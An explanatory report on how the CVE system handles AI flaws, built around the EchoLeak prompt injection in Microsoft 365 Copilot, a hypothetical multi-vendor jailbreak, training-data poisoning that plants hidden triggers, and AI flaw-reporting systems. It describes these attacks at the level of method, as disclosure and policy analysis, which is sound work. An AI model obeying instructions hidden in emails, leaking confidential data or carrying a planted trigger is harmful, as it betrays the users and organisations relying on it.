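Some apparent flaws in models are also ordinary software bugs. A model file can contain malicious code that runs when a program loads it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the fault lies with the loading program or the file format, since a safer format removes the risk. That is right, and it lets the CNA name a product and the version that needs fixing.

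### An email that gives an AI assistant orders

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The flaw, nicknamed EchoLeak, let an outsider send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential information without anyone clicking on anything. Windows Central reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and found no sign that attackers had used it.

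Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June with a CVSS score of 9.3. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the CVE's description of the flaw as "AI command injection". Customers did not need to do anything, according to SecurityWeek.

EchoLeak meets the definition of a vulnerability because it let an outsider read confidential data. It also could have caused significant harm, and the rules recommend an ID for any such vulnerability, even if customers have nothing to install.

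The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules*, last updated in January 2018, excluded flaws found only in an online service that the vendor fully controlled. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for cloud flaws that required no customer action, and Google followed later that year. CVE Board members worried that other CVE Numbering Authorities would misunderstand what this meant for their own obligations.

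A record must now carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. The tag explains why there is nothing to install, but it doesn't settle what to put in the version field. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists "versions prior to the fix released in May 2025". A scanner can't compare that with a software inventory, though a person can at least work out that a company using Copilot that spring was exposed, and ask Microsoft whether anyone took the company's data.

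The number is therefore useful mainly as a record of past flaws. For about four months, Microsoft and the researchers knew that Copilot could leak data, while customers had no reason to restrict it. An operator can also fix a flaw in a hosted service without telling anyone. The rules recommend disclosing serious flaws but don't require it, and outsiders can rarely tell that a service has changed.

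GitLab, a platform for managing code, had a prompt-injection flaw of the same general kind as EchoLeak, but companies can install GitLab on their own servers. The GitLab flaw's record, which CIRCL republishes, gives exact version ranges, such as 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4, as well as a CPE product name and a weakness type specifically for this kind of mistake, CWE-1427. A scanner can use all of this. Most of the difficulty with EchoLeak's record therefore comes from hosting, not from AI.

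AI makes the fix less certain. Microsoft closed one route, but Copilot still has to read emails from strangers. If a differently worded email worked next year, the rules could allow a CNA to call the attack a new vulnerability, treat it as part of an incomplete fix and reuse the old ID, or decide that somebody had only got past an imperfect filter.

### A general jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Suppose a researcher finds a style of request that makes chatbots from four companies give instructions they would normally withhold.

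A jailbreak usually falls outside CVE for two reasons. First, the attacker gets forbidden text but no access to anyone's data or systems, so there may be no security impact. Second, safeguards trained into a model are a good example of an inherently imperfect defense, and CVE's rules generally exclude bypasses of such defenses. The program revised that rule for clarity in August 2026. A CNA could still argue that a safeguard that fails almost every time is "fundamentally ineffective", which would bring the jailbreak within the rules.

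NVIDIA proposes two tests for assigning a CVE ID to a flaw in a model. The model must fail at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says jailbreaks fail both tests. It compares them with SQL injection, in which a website passes a stranger's commands to its database. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website.

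The comparison is only partly convincing. A web developer can keep a stranger's text separate from the database's commands, but Cisco's observation suggests that a developer who builds on a language model has no equally reliable method. This difference could determine whether 200 vulnerable applications built on one model get one CVE ID or 200. Under the CVE rules, if a shared component can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own ID; otherwise, one ID covers the problem everywhere. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate IDs.

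NVIDIA's approach works better when the model can take actions as well as generate text. If a jailbroken assistant deletes a customer's files, the application that gave it permission to do so has an ordinary vulnerability. A vulnerability record can name that application as the affected product, and its developer can fix the flaw by removing the permission.

Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE ID, but the four chatbots come from different companies and do not share code. If their makers did assign IDs, each chatbot should get its own under the rules. Defenders would then have four names for one technique, a situation much like the confusion that led to the creation of CVE in 1999.

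The researcher also has to tell four companies, each with its own process. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, finds that vendors are inconsistent about whether they accept reports of flaws in models, such as prompt injection. Even if all four accept the report, they are unlikely to finish their defenses at the same time. A public warning after the first fix would help attackers use the jailbreak on the other three companies' models.

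### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add material to a model's training data may be able to plant a hidden behavior. For instance, an image classifier might work normally but mislabel images that contain a particular mark.

NVIDIA considers poisoning the one case in which a model itself might deserve a CVE ID, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that people can track. The rules allow this, since a CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has made it malicious. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* therefore goes too far in placing poisoning outside CVE's scope, although it is right that such a flaw may have no conventional patch. Deleting the bad data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The maker has to train a clean model or return to an older one, and users have to replace their copies.

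Finding those copies is the hard part because people adapt freely available models and publish the results under new names. A planted behavior may survive the changes, but a scanner that looks for the original name would miss the adapted versions, just as scanners miss Log4j when a program lists it under another name.

Poisoned data that several companies have used is harder still to handle. Each company's model has learned the behavior separately, and the rule about shared code does not mention shared data. A CNA could name the dataset as the product, but a company that rents a model rarely knows which datasets went into it. A bank's private model would not normally get an ID, because the rules advise against assigning IDs to products that were never publicly available.

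### Where people report other AI flaws

Many problems with AI don't involve security. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women may do serious harm even if no one attacks it. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports for general-purpose AI, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company affected by the flaw.

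In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of that proposal into a working system. They define a flaw in almost the same words the CVE Program uses to define a vulnerability, but CVE requires the violation of a security policy, while they also include policies on safety and "other undesirable effects".

They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The table shows six of the 12 systems, along with FLARE-AI. AVID is a database of AI vulnerabilities, and the AI Incident Database collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD is an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries.

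| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Shares or coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
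| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

Long forms discourage reporting, but short ones can leave out details a developer needs. AI companies told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name, which leaves a gap like the one in a CVE record without a usable product name.

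FLARE-AI starts with a few questions, and the answers determine which others appear. The reporter can then download a machine-readable report or send it to several developers and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including staff from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CISA and MITRE. They also had security researchers test the form with real flaws the researchers had found. The system could save the finder of the four-chatbot jailbreak a lot of paperwork, but it was an early demonstration when they described it. A company's promise to receive reports also does not oblige it to fix anything.

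MITRE's ATLAS catalogs the methods that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. A defender can use it to learn how prompt injection works, but not to check whether a particular assistant is vulnerable. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a list of weaknesses cannot show how attackers exploit them, so the two kinds of record complement each other. Since October 2024, MITRE has also let organizations share AI incidents through ATLAS. That service started with more than 15 participants, far fewer than the 530 CNAs.

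The AI Incident Database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. It is valuable to people who study harm from AI, but it cannot replace CVE because it records incidents rather than the flaws that can cause them. One flaw can cause dozens of incidents, while others, apparently including EchoLeak, cause none.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks, is developing a severity score for AI. The project, AIVSS, aims to cover what CVSS leaves out, such as how far an AI agent can act on its own and which tools it can use. In its 2025 draft (version 0.5), OWASP rated ten such features, averaged the result with the CVSS score, and then adjusted for the likelihood of attack. Averaging can lower the score of a serious flaw. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in an assistant that scores 5 out of 10 on the agent features would get at most 7.15, although the lower agent rating doesn't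 make the data it exposes any less confidential. Defenders could find the separate ratings more useful than the combined score.

The United States has also planned an official center for sharing information about threats to AI, the AI-ISAC. Palo Alto Networks supports the center in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, but the post describes an effort to set it up and reports no results. CISA has a more modest arrangement, a playbook that explains how companies, federal agencies and foreign partners can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary, according to SC Media UK's *CISA Launches AI Sharing Playbook*.

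### Extending CVE or building a separate system

Palo Alto Networks wants the CVE Program to adopt standards for AI vulnerabilities. The best argument for this is that defenders already use CVE. A CVE record for an AI tool can reach thousands of companies immediately, while a new database would have to recruit contributors and persuade scanner makers to connect to it. Zafran adds that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems delays fixes. Both companies sell security products, but the delay is plausible because people will have trouble coordinating a response to a problem they cannot name.

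NVIDIA mainly objects that an ID for something all models do would add noise without telling anyone what to fix. The volume of records in 2026 strengthens that argument. NIST cannot add product names to all the ordinary records it receives, so records with no version or patch would be a poor use of its analysts' time. NVIDIA also has an interest here, because it makes models and the software that runs them, and its approach would keep most complaints about models out of the public record.

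Expanding CVE to cover every AI flaw would also change who has to make the decisions. A CNA's security staff can judge whether an attacker could read a file, but they are less qualified to judge whether a hiring model discriminates, which may depend on statistics and employment law.

The four cases suggest that CVE should continue to cover AI flaws that give an attacker access to data or systems, including flaws in hosted services, and should accept poisoned models that people can download. General jailbreaks and harms without a security impact fit better in a flaw-reporting system such as FLARE-AI. The current rules already permit most of this, so the CVE Program mainly needs to publish worked examples. In October 2025, its Board supported adding case studies to the CVE website.

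A separate system would still need to connect with CVE. If the four-chatbot jailbreak later let someone steal files through an AI agent, the agent's CVE record should cite the original flaw report. That requires a stable public number for each report, and the existing schemes do not even agree on categories. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls the efforts by AVID, MITRE, OWASP and others "incomplete or inconsistent". Researchers struggle to measure how well CVE covers AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and flaws unrelated to AI. A simple label in the CVE record would make such studies much easier.

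### Dependence on the United States, again

American organizations run 10 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. The other two are run by the OECD, based in Paris, and AIAAIC, an incident repository based in Britain. The American systems draw on several sources of money. CISA is a government agency, and MITRE and CERT/CC rely heavily on federal funding, but AI companies pay for their own forms and nonprofits run several databases. A single late contract therefore could not stop them all, whereas one nearly stopped new CVE records in April 2025.

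The systems can survive separately partly because they share so little, but this creates extra work for a reporter who needs to reach several of them. A common service for routing reports would remove that work but could become a new single point of failure. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by publishing its software openly and letting people keep their own reports. It would be safer still if organizations in several countries ran copies.

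Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have jointly advised online service providers, as well as software makers, on handling vulnerability reports and assigning CVE IDs, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. This advice could help with hosted AI if the operators follow it. The OECD is a suitable place for an international incident record because it accepts reports about any AI system and does not depend on a single government, but it cannot make a company fix a model.

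The United States and China also have a direct channel for AI incidents, which the US government announced in September 2026 after a summit, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if an AI agent from one country damaged a network in the other. It is less suited to sharing technical flaws, because an American official who described an unfixed jailbreak would give China a way to misuse American models, and a Chinese official would face the same problem. The developers who could fix the flaw work for companies, so a government that received a warning would still have to pass it on to them. Other countries would learn of the flaw only if one of the two governments, or a developer, chose to tell them.
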